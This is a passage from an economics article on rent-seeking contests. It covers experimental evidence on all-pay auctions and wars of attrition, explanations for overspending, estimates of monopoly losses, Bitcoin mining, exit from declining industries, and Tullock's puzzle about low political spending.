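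Larger groups also overspend in all-pay auctions. Douglas Davis and Robert Reilly (1998) ran both an all-pay auction and a lottery contest for 15 rounds. Potters and colleagues say there were four contestants, while Hörisch and Kirchkamp say there were five. People spent more in the auction than in the lottery, and persistently more than the equilibrium amount in both. Experience made no significant difference. Potters and colleagues object that the participants had limited cash, which changes the equilibrium, and that an all-pay auction with more than two contestants has many equilibria. The second objection matters little because expected total spending is the same in every equilibrium.

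Uri Gneezy and Rann Smorodinsky (2006) ran all-pay auctions with groups of 4, 8 and 12 people who stayed together for ten rounds. Hörisch and Kirchkamp list the result as overbidding.

### Wars of attrition

Hörisch and Kirchkamp compared the two payment rules directly in Mannheim in 2004. Pairs competed for a prize of 100 units, worth half a euro, usually for 24 rounds. Most people kept the same opponent for six rounds at a time. In the treatments that allow a direct comparison, each person's private cost was between 2.2 and 4.4 units per second and changed every round.

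Everyone in the all-pay auction and some participants in the war of attrition chose a number of seconds in advance. The others played the war of attrition live, watching their costs rise on screen until one of them pressed a button to stop. Both versions of the war of attrition have the same equilibrium.

| Contest | People | Planned time, compared with equilibrium | 95 percent confidence interval | Time paid for, compared with equilibrium |
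|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-pay auction, chosen in advance | 44 | +13% | −5% to +32% | −4% |
| War of attrition, chosen in advance | 50 | −8% | −23% to +8% | −11% |
| War of attrition, visible clock | 82 | −18% | −30% to −6% | −21% |

In equilibrium, someone with a cost of 3.3 units per second stays for 18 seconds, so a shortfall of 18 percent means leaving after about 15. Among the results for planned times, only this shortfall, in the live version, is clearly more than chance. The overbidding in the all-pay auction agrees with most earlier experiments but is weak evidence by itself. People did not move closer to the equilibrium over time, and changing opponents every round made no significant difference in the live version.

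Risk aversion may explain part of the underbidding. In a war of attrition, people whose attitude to risk does not depend on their wealth behave as if the prize were smaller, so they all plan shorter waits. Waits would fall by 18 percent if people valued an even chance of winning 100 units at about 45. But risk aversion would shorten waits equally with and without a clock, so it would not explain why people gave up earlier when they could watch their costs rise. Hörisch and Kirchkamp say they do not know the reason.

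Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2013), in *War of Attrition*, found no general underbidding, although their contest also ran live. They presented it as a market with room for only one profitable firm. Each of the 190 participants played 20 rounds, with a new random rival each round. A firm earned 100 points a second while its rival stayed and 400 after the rival left, minus a private cost per second. Each second there was a 1 percent chance that the round would end. Participants received $1 for every 3,000 points from one randomly chosen round. A firm with a cost of 250 points a second could expect to earn $5 in that round if its rival left immediately.

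In the last ten rounds, the higher-cost firm left first in 76 percent of pairs and the lower-cost firm in 18 percent. In the rest, the round ended before either firm left. The median difference between actual and predicted exit times was zero.

This experiment also tested the effect of rivals that have no reason to quit. When costs ranged from 40 to 460, one firm in seven had a cost below 100 and could make a profit even if its rival stayed. Only about one in sixty could when costs ranged from 95 to 405. As the theory predicts, fights were shorter with the wider range of costs.

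The two studies disagree about underbidding, and they differ in too many ways to tell why. Neither finds the overspending that is common in Tullock contests. Predictions that someone will concede immediately have been less accurate. Oprea and colleagues cite an experiment by Marc Bilodeau, Jason Childs and Stuart Mestelman in which three people with known costs each waited for another to volunteer. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, one particular person volunteers at once, but in the experiment that person volunteered only 41 percent of the time.

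### Joy of winning

People may overspend because they enjoy winning, make mistakes, misjudge their chances or want to do better than others. The table compares the average spending that Lim and colleagues observed with what several of these explanations imply for a prize of $10.

| Spending per person | 2 people | 4 people | 9 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | $2.50 | $1.88 | $0.99 |
| Observed | $3.31 | $3.00 | $3.26 |
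| Random mistakes, fitted to the data | $3.45 | $3.07 | $3.21 |
| Misjudged odds | $1.28 | $1.07 | $0.85 |
| Overconfidence, highest possible amount | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Concern only for relative payoff | $5.00 | $2.50 | $1.11 |

If winning is worth an extra w to people, they should spend as if the prize were V + w. Sheremeta tested for this by having groups of four compete for a prize of 120 in 30 rounds, and then for a prize of zero. More than 40 percent of people still spent something when the prize was zero, and they tended to have spent more when it was 120.

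Joy of winning therefore seems to exist, but a fixed amount of it cannot explain the effect of group size. To match the observed spending, winning would have to be worth an extra $3.24 in groups of two and $23 in groups of nine. Joy of winning should also lengthen planned waits in a war of attrition by the same percentage as it raises spending in a lottery contest, but neither study of the war of attrition found longer waits. In Amsterdam, students overspent by 68 percent in the lottery but did not overspend in the two-person all-pay auction.

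### Mistakes

Errors can raise average spending even if people are equally prone to all kinds of error, because there is more room to err upwards. Someone who chose at random between $0 and $12 would spend $6 on average, far above the equilibrium amount. Lim and colleagues use a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which people choose better options more often but not always. The probability of spending x is proportional to

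e^(λu(x)),

where u(x) is the expected payoff from spending x, given that others make similar errors. At λ = 0 people choose at random, and as λ grows the errors disappear. The model fits the averages well, but partly because Lim and colleagues estimated λ separately for each group size. It is 0.64 for groups of two and 0.32 for groups of nine.

The larger groups also showed independent signs of confusion. In groups of two, 65 percent of changes in spending were toward the best response to the previous round. In groups of nine, only 49 percent were, no better than chance.

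Sheremeta describes a sharper test of whether people overspend because they enjoy winning or because they make mistakes. Four people competed for a prize of 120, for which the equilibrium spending is 22.5 each. They spent 29.3 on average when the limit was 60 each, and 21.0 when it was 40. Random choices would average 30 and 20. A moderate joy of winning would have raised spending above equilibrium under both limits, so the result favours mistakes as the explanation.

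The effect of mistakes in a war of attrition depends on how people make them. In a live contest, a player who stays a second too long can still leave, but leaving too early is irreversible. Frequent small errors could therefore produce the underbidding that Hörisch and Kirchkamp found when they used a clock. But exits were just as irreversible in the market experiment, where the typical exit time was close to the prediction. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly.

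### Misjudged odds and overconfidence

Psychologists have found that people tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Eyal Baharad and Shmuel Nitzan showed that this can lead a large group of contestants to spend more in total than the prize is worth. Sheremeta calculates that total spending slightly exceeds the prize's value when there are 15 contestants and the distortion matches a standard estimate.

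In smaller groups, the same distortion reduces spending. A person with an even chance of winning treats an increase of one percentage point as only about half a point, so extra effort seems less worthwhile. Two contestants would then spend about half the equilibrium amount, but real pairs usually spend more than the full equilibrium amount.

Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, study people who overrate their own effort. Each contestant in a lottery contest believes that one unit of effort buys λ tickets instead of one, where λ is greater than 1. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the model of mistakes.) Everyone knows that the others think the same about themselves. Each then spends

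λ(n − 1)V / (λ + n − 1)².

With two contestants, overconfidence always lowers spending, because people who think they are ahead see less need for effort. With three or more, moderate overconfidence raises spending, because it makes extra effort seem more effective when the chance of winning is small. Five contestants together spend the full value of the prize if each overestimates the effect of their own effort by a factor λ of about 1.53.

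But the formula never gives spending of more than a quarter of the prize per person. The students in Lim and colleagues' experiment spent more than that in groups of every size, so overconfidence of this kind cannot be the whole explanation. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris leave laboratory tests to future research.

Both biases should lengthen a war of attrition if they lead people to overestimate the chance that a rival is about to quit, but the experiments show no such delays. Suppose two firms each spend 1 a day fighting for a licence worth 100, and each believes that the other leaves at twice the true rate. Each is then indifferent between staying and leaving when the other's true rate is 0.5 percent a day instead of 1 percent. The average fight would last 100 days and cost the firms 200 in total.

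### Relative standing and evolution

People may also care about doing better than their rivals. Sheremeta reports an experiment he ran with Shakun Mago and Anya Samak in which 67 percent of participants behaved as if they cared about this.

Evolution could favour such behaviour. An evolutionarily stable strategy is normally also a Nash equilibrium, but it need not be in a small population, where a contestant can do better than its rivals by harming them, even if this also lowers its own payoff. Burkhard Hehenkamp, Wolfgang Leininger and Alexandre Possajennikov worked out the consequences for Tullock's contest in 2004, and Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018), in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, extended their result.

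Suppose that n − 1 contestants spend x each and one mutant spends y. The mutant's expected payoff minus that of each other contestant is

V(yʳ − xʳ) / (yʳ + (n − 1)xʳ) − (y − x).

This difference is zero when y equals x. For x to be stable, no other y may make it positive, so it must reach its maximum at y = x. Differentiating with respect to y and then setting y equal to x gives

rV / (nx) − 1 = 0, and therefore x = rV/n.

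Contestants spend rV in total, compared with r(n − 1)V/n in Nash equilibrium. Gu and colleagues prove this result for r up to n/(n − 1). Total spending equals the value of the prize at r = 1 and exceeds it when r is higher.

For example, two firms in a lottery contest for 100 would spend 50 each and expect to gain nothing. If one cut its spending to 25, it would gain 8.3 on average, and its rival would gain 16.7. A firm that cares about profit would make the cut, but one that cares only about its lead over its rival would not.

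This theory predicts that the excess in spending is largest in groups of two, at 100 percent, and only 12.5 percent in groups of nine. Lim and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with an excess of 32 percent in groups of two and 230 percent in groups of nine.

The war of attrition provides an even harder test. Two contestants with equal costs pay the same amount, so waiting does not affect the gap between them, and someone who cared only about relative payoff would never leave. Suppose instead that people subtract a fraction s of their rival's payoff from their own. In a two-person lottery contest, they spend 1 + s times the usual amount. In the symmetric war of attrition, the prize is worth 1 + s times as much to them and waiting costs only 1 − s times as much, so the average planned wait is

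V(1 + s) / (1 − s).

A value of 0.32 for s would explain the excess in Lim and colleagues' groups of two, but it would also nearly double planned waits, and neither war-of-attrition experiment found anything close to that.

### Students and small stakes

Laboratory experiments are good for isolating the effect of a rule, because experimenters can change the rule while keeping the prize and the kind of participant the same. They provide less evidence about how much firms would spend on a licence worth millions. Sheremeta considers it an open question whether people overspend outside the laboratory when the stakes are high.

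Participants usually play with money that the experimenters have just given them. In an experiment by Curtis Price and Sheremeta, people who first had to earn their money spent less on the contest.

Mistakes also cost people little money. In the groups of two that Lim and colleagues studied, the best choice would have earned about $0.88 more than people earned on average. Since only one round in ten counted, that was worth about 9 cents a round. Larger losses don't necessarily lead people to spend less. In groups of nine, people could have gained about 21 cents a round by spending nothing, yet their changes in spending were less likely to be in the right direction than those in groups of two.

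Unlike students, firms can hire advisers, and repeated losses may put them out of business. Both should reduce overspending, but newcomers could still make the same mistakes. Lim and colleagues suggest that their results may apply most directly to fundraising raffles, because their instructions described the contest as a lottery.

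## Implications for economic competition

A monopoly can harm society through the high price it charges and through the resources that firms use up competing for it. The contest models help analyze the second harm, but economists first need to know how large it could be compared with the first.

### The triangle and the rectangle

Suppose the price of an imported good is 30 minus the number of units sold, and each unit costs importers 10. Under competition, the price is 10 and customers buy 20 units. A firm with the only import licence makes the most profit, 100, by selling 10 units at a price of 20.

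Customers pay that 100 by spending an extra 10 on each unit they still buy. They also go without ten units that were worth between 10 and 20 each to them and would have cost 10 each to supply. The value lost on those units is ½ × 10 × 10 = 50. On a graph of demand, this loss is a triangle, which economists call Harberger's triangle after Arnold Harberger, who estimated such losses for the United States in 1954. The profit is a rectangle, which they call Tullock's rectangle.

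If all contest spending is wasteful, the total loss is the triangle plus the dissipation rate times the rectangle. The table gives this loss for the monopoly price of 20 and for a price of 12, which a firm might charge if it feared new competitors.

| Price | Triangle | Rectangle | Loss at a dissipation rate of 0 | Loss at 0.5 | Loss at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
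| 12 | 2 | 36 | 2 | 20 | 38 |

Two equal firms would dissipate half of the rectangle in a lottery contest and all of it, on average, in an all-pay auction. Full dissipation triples the loss at a price of 20 and makes it 19 times as large at a price of 12. The multiple is greater at the lower price because a small price increase prevents few purchases but raises the price of all the others. If most overcharges are small, an estimate of their cost depends almost entirely on the dissipation rate.

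The dissipation rate can also decide whether a merger is worth allowing. Suppose a merger reduces unit cost from 10 to 9 but raises the price from 10 to 12. The firms save 18 on the 18 units they still sell, and the deadweight loss is only 2, so society gains 16. Oliver Williamson used this kind of comparison to argue that courts should consider cost savings. Posner replied that firms also spend money to obtain the profit from a merger, for example on lawyers and on persuading the government. The profit here is 54, so the gain of 16 disappears once firms spend 30 percent of it. Posner assumed that they would spend all of it, which would turn the gain into a loss of 38. The true rate could be much lower, since outsiders cannot always compete for the profit from another firm's merger.

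### Early estimates for the United States

Harberger estimated that the deadweight loss from monopoly in American manufacturing was no more than 0.1 percent of national product, assuming that prices were about 6 percent above the competitive level. Posner calculated that the corresponding monopoly profits would be about 33 times as large, so the total loss would rise to 3.4 percent if firms spent all of those profits competing for monopolies. But he did not trust this figure, because Harberger had inferred prices from profits, and the accounts of a firm that spent heavily to obtain its monopoly show little profit.

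Posner used price studies of six regulated trades, including trucking, milk and airlines, where regulation had raised prices by 11 to 67 percent. He estimated that the loss averaged about 20 percent of revenue. He applied that average to half of the output of all regulated industries and got a loss of 1.7 percent of national product. For manufacturing and mining, where he thought prices were about 2 percent too high, he estimated a loss of 0.6 percent.

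The figure for regulation in the 1974 working paper is too low by Posner's own method. He put air fares 66 percent above the competitive level, which makes the rectangle 0.66/1.66, or 40 percent, of revenue. The triangle is half as large, at 20 percent. The total should be their sum, 60 percent, but he gives 20 percent, which is the rectangle minus the triangle. Correcting the whole table roughly doubles his estimate for regulation, to between 3 and 4 percent of national product. The estimate for manufacturing hardly changes because its triangle is tiny.

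Cowling and Mueller (1978), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly Power*, found much larger losses from private firms. They used accounts from 734 large American companies for 1963 to 1966 and treated any return on capital above 12 percent as monopoly profit. They also assumed each firm charged the price that maximised its profit, given how it expected rivals to respond. Under that assumption, the triangle is half the profit, as in the example with a price of 20. They gave four measures of the loss, each adding something to the one before.

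| What the measure counts | Loss as a share of gross corporate product |
|---|---|
| Triangles only | 4.0% |
| Larger triangles, with advertising treated as part of profit | 6.5% |
| The same, plus all advertising as waste | 12.3% |
| The same, plus after-tax monopoly profits | 13.1% |

The last step is to estimate what losers spent from winners' profits. This works if dissipation is complete. In Posner's example, ten firms each spend $100,000 on an equal chance of a monopoly worth $1 million. The winner gains $900,000, which is exactly what the nine losers spent. But in a two-firm lottery contest for 100, the winner gains 75 and the loser spends only 25, so this method would overstate the loser's spending threefold.

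Counting advertising as waste makes a much bigger difference. The telephone company AT&T earned no monopoly profit by Cowling and Mueller's definition, yet their table lists it as causing a social loss of about $1 billion a year, entirely because of its advertising. Cowling and Mueller acknowledged that treating all advertising as waste was extreme, since some of it informs buyers. They replied that sellers provide biased information, and cited work by Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman showing that monopolies advertise too much even by the tastes customers have after seeing the advertisements, though this does not make all advertising worthless. Hillman and Ursprung attribute the high estimates to the treatment of all advertising as waste and point to a defence of markets that Stephen Littlechild published in 1981.

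The lowest figure, 4 percent, depends on how much more customers would buy if prices fell, not on advertising. When Cowling and Mueller applied Harberger's assumption about demand to the same firms, the loss dropped to 0.4 percent. They also accepted that competition would later remove some of the profits they measured.

These calculations omit waste inside protected firms. In studies described by the Minneapolis Fed (2012), productivity often doubled within a few years after an industry lost its monopoly. These industries had been wasting inputs worth as much as 20 to 30 percent of their value added. This loss would exist even if nobody had spent anything to obtain the monopoly.

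### Spending and social loss

Contestants' spending may overstate society's loss. Suppose that two firms spend a total of 50 competing for an import licence: 10 on bribes to officials, 15 on trial deliveries that customers value at 9, and 25 on lobbyists who could have done other work of the same value.

| Spending | Cost to the firms | Benefit to others | Social loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes | 10 | 10 | 0 |
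| Trial deliveries | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Lobbyists' time | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Total | 50 | 19 | 31 |

Including the triangle of 50, the monopoly costs society 81 instead of 100. The bribes may cause further losses if they lead people to compete for official posts, as Krueger and Posner argued.

Effort spent competing for a rent can be partly useful. When American regulators kept fares high, airlines competed by offering better service until their costs had risen to match the fares. Posner recognised that passengers valued the better service, but at less than it cost, since airlines would otherwise have offered it without regulation. *Social costs of monopoly and regulation*, a case study of a domestic airline industry, tested his simplifying assumption that the whole rent is wasted. It found that the assumption can seriously overstate the loss, for instance when a regulated airline uses its rent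 to attract customers from unregulated competitors. Hahn and Hird, in *The Costs and Benefits of Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion about earlier estimates of the cost of economic regulation, which often counted transfers as losses, but still found the remaining cost to be large.

Makovi (2015), in *The Welfare Costs of Rent-Seeking*, goes further and argues that lobbying budgets are also transfers, because lobbyists are members of society and do not regard their salaries as wasted. This is true of the money but not of the lobbyists' time. If a lobbyist earns 25 and could have produced 20 as an engineer, society loses the 20 and only the other 5 is a transfer. Makovi also denies that economists can add one person's gains to another's losses. That objection applies equally to Harberger's triangle, so anyone who accepts it must give up all of these estimates.

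In the 1970s the American government awarded television licences after formal hearings, and applicants spent heavily to win them. Posner favoured an auction, which would replace much of this spending with a payment to the public. If two firms both value the import licence at 100 and only the winner pays, the government collects 100 and the firms have no reason to pay for lobbying, provided that they cannot rig the auction. But customers still pay 20, so the deadweight loss of 50 remains unless the government lets other importers in.

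### When rent seeking shrinks the rent

A fixed prize is a reasonable assumption for one licence, but less so for a whole economy, where people who compete for rents have less time to produce. *Efficiency and Equity* (Heijdra and Heijnen, 2021) places a Tullock contest inside such an economy. A monopoly supplies one good, competitive firms supply another, and labour is the only input. People divide their time between working for a wage and competing for shares of the monopoly's profit. When people work less, total income falls, customers buy less from the monopoly, and its profit falls in proportion.

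Suppose there are 100 people, the wage is 1, and the monopoly earns 0.5 for every person at work. Everyone is equally good at rent seeking, and the shares follow Tullock's formula. Heijdra and Heijnen's results then imply that the labour left for production is 100/(1 + 0.5r).

| Contest | Labour in production | Labour spent on rent seeking | Monopoly profit | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 50 | 150 |
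| r = 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 120 |
| r = 1 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 100 |

The dissipation rate equals r, as it does in Tullock's formula when there are very many contestants. But total income falls by more than the wages people give up. At r = 0.5, people give up wages of 20 and total income falls by 30, because each person who stops working also reduces the monopoly's profit by 0.5. Counting only the lost wages would therefore miss a third of the loss. The deadweight triangle is additional, since the monopoly price distorts what people buy even when everyone works.

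The results change if some people are much better at rent seeking than others. At r = 1, the best rent seekers do nothing else and everyone else works. When ability is very unevenly distributed (Pareto with an exponent of 1.5), only 14 of the 100 people seek rents, and total income is 129 instead of 100. But those 14 earn three times the wage on average. Heijdra and Heijnen conclude that an economy with few rent seekers tends to be richer and more unequal.

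Heijdra and Heijnen also consider a tax on rents, whose revenue the government shares out equally. The tax leads the weaker rent seekers to return to work, which raises the monopoly's profit and leaves fewer people to divide it. In one of their examples, a 20 percent tax makes everyone better off, including the most successful rent seekers. The model assumes that rent seeking produces nothing of value, and they do not estimate how much rent seeking occurs in any real economy.

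### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is a rare case in which economists know the contest success function exactly. Miners run computers that make random guesses at a mathematical puzzle. Whoever solves it first adds the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and collects a reward. A miner's chance of winning equals its share of the total computing power, as in a lottery contest.

Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, describes the result of free entry with a zero-profit condition:

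N × c = p.

Here N is the computing power in use, c is the cost of running one unit of it for the average time between blocks, and p is the reward for a block. The cost includes electricity and the rental value of the equipment. Budish puts the average reward in recent years at about $250,000 a block, or $36 million a day. Since April 2024 miners have received 3.125 new bitcoins plus fees for each block, so the reward is close to $250,000 when a bitcoin costs $80,000. If miners break even, they spend $36 million a day, or about $13 billion a year.

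If one unit of computing power costs $1 per block, miners will run 250,000 units. If the reward doubles, they will run 500,000, but the software will make the puzzle harder until a block again takes about ten minutes. This adjustment keeps the model close to Tullock's because miners, unlike firms in some research races, cannot offset the cost of faster spending by finishing sooner, except briefly before it takes effect.

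Dissipation is complete only if all miners have the same costs and each is small. Suppose that 100,000 of the 250,000 units belong to miners with cheap electricity and cost $0.60 each. The least efficient miners still break even, but total spending is $210,000, or 84 percent of the reward. Spending would also fall short of the reward if there were only a few large miners. Ten equal miners in a lottery contest, for example, would spend 90 percent of it. Budish cites evidence that mining is concentrated, but also a study by Julien Prat and Benjamin Walter that found the zero-profit condition broadly consistent with how miners behave, allowing for the time and cost of adjusting their equipment.

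Bitcoin mining uses between 0.3 and 0.8 percent of the world's electricity, according to estimates that Budish quotes. Unlike lobbying, mining provides a service, because the miners' spending makes it expensive for anyone to gain control of most of the computing power. Someone with that control could rewrite recent transactions and spend the same coins twice.

Budish mainly argues that this kind of security is very expensive. Suppose that an attacker needs as much computing as honest miners use for 12 blocks. An attack then costs 12 × $250,000 = $3 million, so the ledger is safe only if nobody could gain more than that from attacking it. Protecting it against an attack worth $3 billion would take a reward of $250 million a block, or about $13 trillion a year. A bank can protect much larger sums for less because courts and police deter thieves without guarding every transaction.

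Budish allows for an exception because mining equipment is highly specialised, and an attack that destroyed confidence in Bitcoin would make the attacker's own machines lose their value. This could make an attack thousands of times more expensive, which may explain why nobody has yet carried one out. But this protection depends on the danger that the currency will collapse. A smaller reward would reduce both security and spending on mining, so a high dissipation rate does not by itself show that the reward is too large.

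### Leaving a shrinking market

When demand falls, several firms may lose money in a market that could still support one of them. Each wants the others to leave first. The losses continue only until enough rivals have gone, so this is a war of attrition.

In *Exit*, Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1985) predict that the largest firm will leave the market first if all firms have the same cost per unit. Suppose a large plant produces 4 units and a small one produces 2, each must either run at full capacity or shut down, and every unit costs 4. The price is 14 minus total output, and it falls by a further 1 every year.

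| Plants open | Price after t years | Price covers cost until |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 − t | Year 4 |
| Large plant only | 10 − t | Year 6 |
| Small plant only | 12 − t | Year 8 |

The large plant will certainly close by year 6, since it would then lose money even without a rival. Just before year 6, the small plant's owner will therefore accept a brief loss to have the market alone until year 8. The large plant's owner knows this and has no reason to wait for year 6. The same reasoning applies at each earlier moment back to year 4, when both plants would start to lose money. The large plant therefore closes in year 4, and neither owner loses money trying to outlast the other.

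A large plant can survive longer if its size makes it cheaper to run, but Ghemawat and Nalebuff found that the necessary advantage may be surprisingly big. In this example, its cost per unit would have to be less than half that of the small plant. The prediction also changes if firms can reduce capacity gradually. *The Devolution of Declining Industries* (Ghemawat and Nalebuff, 1990) shows that the large firm then shrinks first, until it is the same size as its rival. The large firm gains more from cutting output because it has more remaining sales that benefit from the higher price.

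Firms fight only if there is some uncertainty about who will give way. In Fudenberg and Tirole's *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (1986), this uncertainty arises because neither firm knows the other's costs.

*Estimating a War of Attrition* (Takahashi, 2015) extended this model to markets with more than two firms and applied it to American cinemas in the 1950s, when they were losing audiences to television. Most of a cinema's costs were fixed, and a single-screen cinema could not easily shrink, so its main choice was whether to stay open. Takahashi estimated that competition between cinemas delayed closures by an average of 2.7 years, compared with the timing that would have maximised the industry's total profit.

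An earlier version of the paper, from 2013, explains how Takahashi reached this result. The data covered 2,606 local markets from 1949 to 1955. Takahashi estimated how fast television reduced demand partly from closures in towns with one cinema, where the cinema had no rival to outlast. The number of cinemas in each market in 1949 was used to help estimate how much rivals reduced one another's profits. Takahashi then used the model to calculate when cinemas would have closed if they had known each other's costs, and when a single manager of the whole industry would have closed them.

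| Markets | Average delay from ordinary competition | Average delay from hidden costs | Median loss of profit from ordinary competition | Median loss of profit from hidden costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cinemas | 2.22 years | 0.15 years | 7.2% | 0.70% |
| All markets | 2.58 years | 0.10 years | 4.7% | 0.22% |

Hidden costs caused less than 4 percent of the total delay, and only this part represents cinemas losing money in the hope of outlasting a rival. Nearly all of the rest came from cinemas that were still covering their own costs and ignored the business they took from others. The percentages compare the losses with all of the cinemas' profits, so they are not dissipation rates, but they suggest that cinemas lost little by trying to outlast each other.

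Falling demand probably helped to limit the cinemas' losses from delaying closure, because waiting became more expensive each year and the prize became smaller. When Takahashi simulated the same markets with constant demand, hidden costs delayed closures by 1.06 years on average, about ten times as long as with falling demand. Firms competing over a new technology might therefore waste far more than firms in a declining industry. These results depend heavily on the model, since nobody can observe when the cinemas would have closed under other conditions.

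The delay in closing cinemas was not necessarily bad for society, because filmgoers had more cinemas to choose from in the meantime. Takahashi could not value that benefit without data on prices and attendance. More recently, the American bookshop chain Borders lost money from 2006 until it went bankrupt in 2011, but it reduced its superstores only from 528 in 2005 to 511 in 2009. Its shareholders lost money and its rival Barnes & Noble lost sales, while readers kept their local shops for longer.

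### Choosing a model

Three facts are usually enough to choose between the models: whether contestants commit their effort in advance, whether the winner stops expending effort when its rival quits, and how reliably the contestant who exerts more effort wins.

| Contest | Committed in advance? | Stops when the rival quits? | How surely does more effort win? | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying a minister who has wide discretion | Mostly | No | Often, but far from always | Tullock contest with a low r |
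| Mining a block of bitcoin | Equipment yes, electricity no | No | Chance equals share of effort | Lottery contest |
| Bidding for a licence with precise scoring | Yes | No | Almost certainly | All-pay auction |
| Two cinemas in a shrinking town | No | Yes | The one that stays longer always wins | War of attrition |

Records of past contests can help estimate r in Tullock's model. If firms that are outspent by 60 to 40 win about 40 percent of the time, r is close to 1. If they win only 2 percent of the time, r is around 10 and the all-pay auction is a good approximation. The records need to include the losers' spending, which is often the hardest part to find.

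Some contests combine features of the all-pay auction and the war of attrition. In a price war, for example, a shop's daily losses end when its rival closes, but the shop may also have bought extra stock in advance. If the shops are equal, the all-pay auction and the symmetric war of attrition predict the same average spending, so the choice between them matters little. If the shops are unequal, the analysis should include the stock, because even a small commitment can lead the weaker shop to close at once.

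## Implications for political competition

Recorded political spending is a far smaller share of the prize than in the contest models. Two equal firms together spend half the value of the prize in the lottery contest and, on average, all of it in the all-pay auction. In 1972 Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaigns then cost about $200 million, while the policies at stake were worth hundreds of billions. Economists call this gap Tullock's puzzle, or the Tullock paradox.

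### The size of the gap

Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, repeated the comparison for the 2000 elections. Candidates and parties raised nearly $3 billion, while the federal government spent $2 trillion. The gap was also wide for particular industries.

| Industry | Campaign contributions | Policy | Contributions as a share of the policy's value |
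|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | $13.2 million | $134 billion of contracts | 0.01% |
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million | $1.7 billion of energy subsidies | 2% |
| Crops | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion of loans and price supports | 0.015% |
| Dairy | $1.3 million | Almost $1 billion of price supports | 0.13% |
| Sugar (1985) | $192,000 | $1.1 billion a year from consumers | 0.017% |

These figures predate the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which allowed corporations and unions to spend unlimited amounts on campaigning independently of candidates.

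The last column also understates the dissipation rate, because only part of a policy's value is rent. Defence companies spend most of the $134 billion on making weapons. But even if only 1 percent of the $134 billion were rent, contributions would equal only 1 percent of that rent. Two equal firms in a Tullock contest would spend that small a share of the rent only if r were 0.02, in which case effort would have almost no effect on who wins.

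Legal limits explain little of the gap. In 2000 a political action committee (PAC), through which an American company or union gives to candidates, could give each candidate up to $10,000 per election cycle. The average contribution was $1,700, and only 4 percent of contributions were at or near the limit. If PACs had given the maximum to every candidate they already supported, they would have given six times as much.

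Government policy surely affects all of the 500 largest American companies, yet 40 percent of them had no PAC. If contributions brought such high returns, more of these companies should want to make them.

### Weak rivals and shared benefits

Unequal rivals spend less than equal ones, but inequality would have to be extreme to explain these figures. If the stronger firm values the prize at 100, total spending falls to 1 only when its rival values it at about 1 in a lottery contest, or about 2 in an all-pay auction. If both firms value the prize at 100 but the ministry favours one of them, it would have to count each of the favourite's lottery tickets nearly 200 times for total spending to fall to 1. Competing defence companies are unlikely to be that unequal.

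In some models, a few donors instead have a monopoly on campaign money, so politicians compete for it and donors get large benefits for small contributions. Ansolabehere and colleagues find this unrealistic because other firms are free to give too.

Many policies benefit a whole industry, including firms that did not pay for the lobbying. Suppose two industries, each with ten equal firms, compete in a lottery contest for a policy worth 100 to the winning industry, or 10 to each of its firms. A firm that adds 1 to its industry's campaign pays the full cost and gets a tenth of the benefit. The firms therefore stop contributing when their industry's campaign reaches 2.5, the amount one firm would spend against a single rival for a prize of 10. The two industries spend 5 in total, instead of the 50 they would spend if each acted as a single firm. With a thousand firms in each industry, they would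 spend 0.05.

Free riding can therefore reduce spending to the levels in the table. It is especially damaging to large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a monopoly would bring one producer 100 and cost a million consumers 0.00015 each, or 150 in total. The consumers spend almost nothing to oppose it, so the producer needs to spend very little to be almost certain of winning. The monopoly still costs consumers 150, as it would after an expensive contest.

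This explanation works better for farm subsidies than for defence contracts, since each contract goes to a particular company. Industries can also reduce free riding by forming trade associations that charge their members dues.

### Indirect transfers and hidden spending

Hillman and Long report that Tullock himself suggested shared benefits as one reason for low spending. His other reason was that politicians in democracies cannot openly hand out money, so they use indirect and inefficient methods. For example, a city might run nearly empty buses to provide well-paid jobs for drivers. Paying the drivers to stay at home would be cheaper, but voters would object.

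Suppose the buses cost taxpayers 100, carry no passengers and leave the drivers only 10 better off. The prize is then 10, and two equal groups in a lottery contest would spend a combined 5 on it. This dissipates half of the rent, but the rate looks like 5 percent if it is measured against the 100 spent on the buses. The inefficient transfer wastes another 90.

Records of campaign contributions also omit much of what people spend, including lobbyists' fees and the time that managers spend with officials. Che and Gale, in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, add opinion surveys, advertisements and letter-writing campaigns. Hillman and Long note that successful rent seekers usually credit their own competence, so surveys of firms would not reveal the missing amounts. But hidden spending would have to be enormous to close the gap by itself. To have spent half of one year's $1.1 billion, the sugar industry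 would have needed unrecorded spending of nearly 3,000 times its recorded contributions.

### When a larger prize is worth proportionately less

Contestants may also care less about each additional unit of a large prize. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2020), in *Rent dissipation in share contests*, study contests in which people divide a prize in proportion to their efforts. In one version, a share of size z is worth √z to the person who receives it, and each unit of effort costs 1. Two equal contestants then spend the following amounts:

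| Prize | Total spending | Dissipation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.035 | 354% |
| 1 | 0.35 | 35% |
| 100 | 3.5 | 3.5% |
| 10,000 | 35 | 0.35% |

A prize 100 times as large attracts only ten times as much spending. Dickson and colleagues argue that this could explain both why groups spend little on valuable policies and why people overspend on small prizes in laboratory experiments.

The model assumes that the value of extra winnings falls while the cost of extra spending stays the same. This fits a contest over the content of a law, where a group may care most about the first few concessions. It fits a contest for money less well, because a company can use its winnings to pay lobbyists, so a dollar won should be worth as much to it as a dollar spent.

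### Whether contributions buy votes

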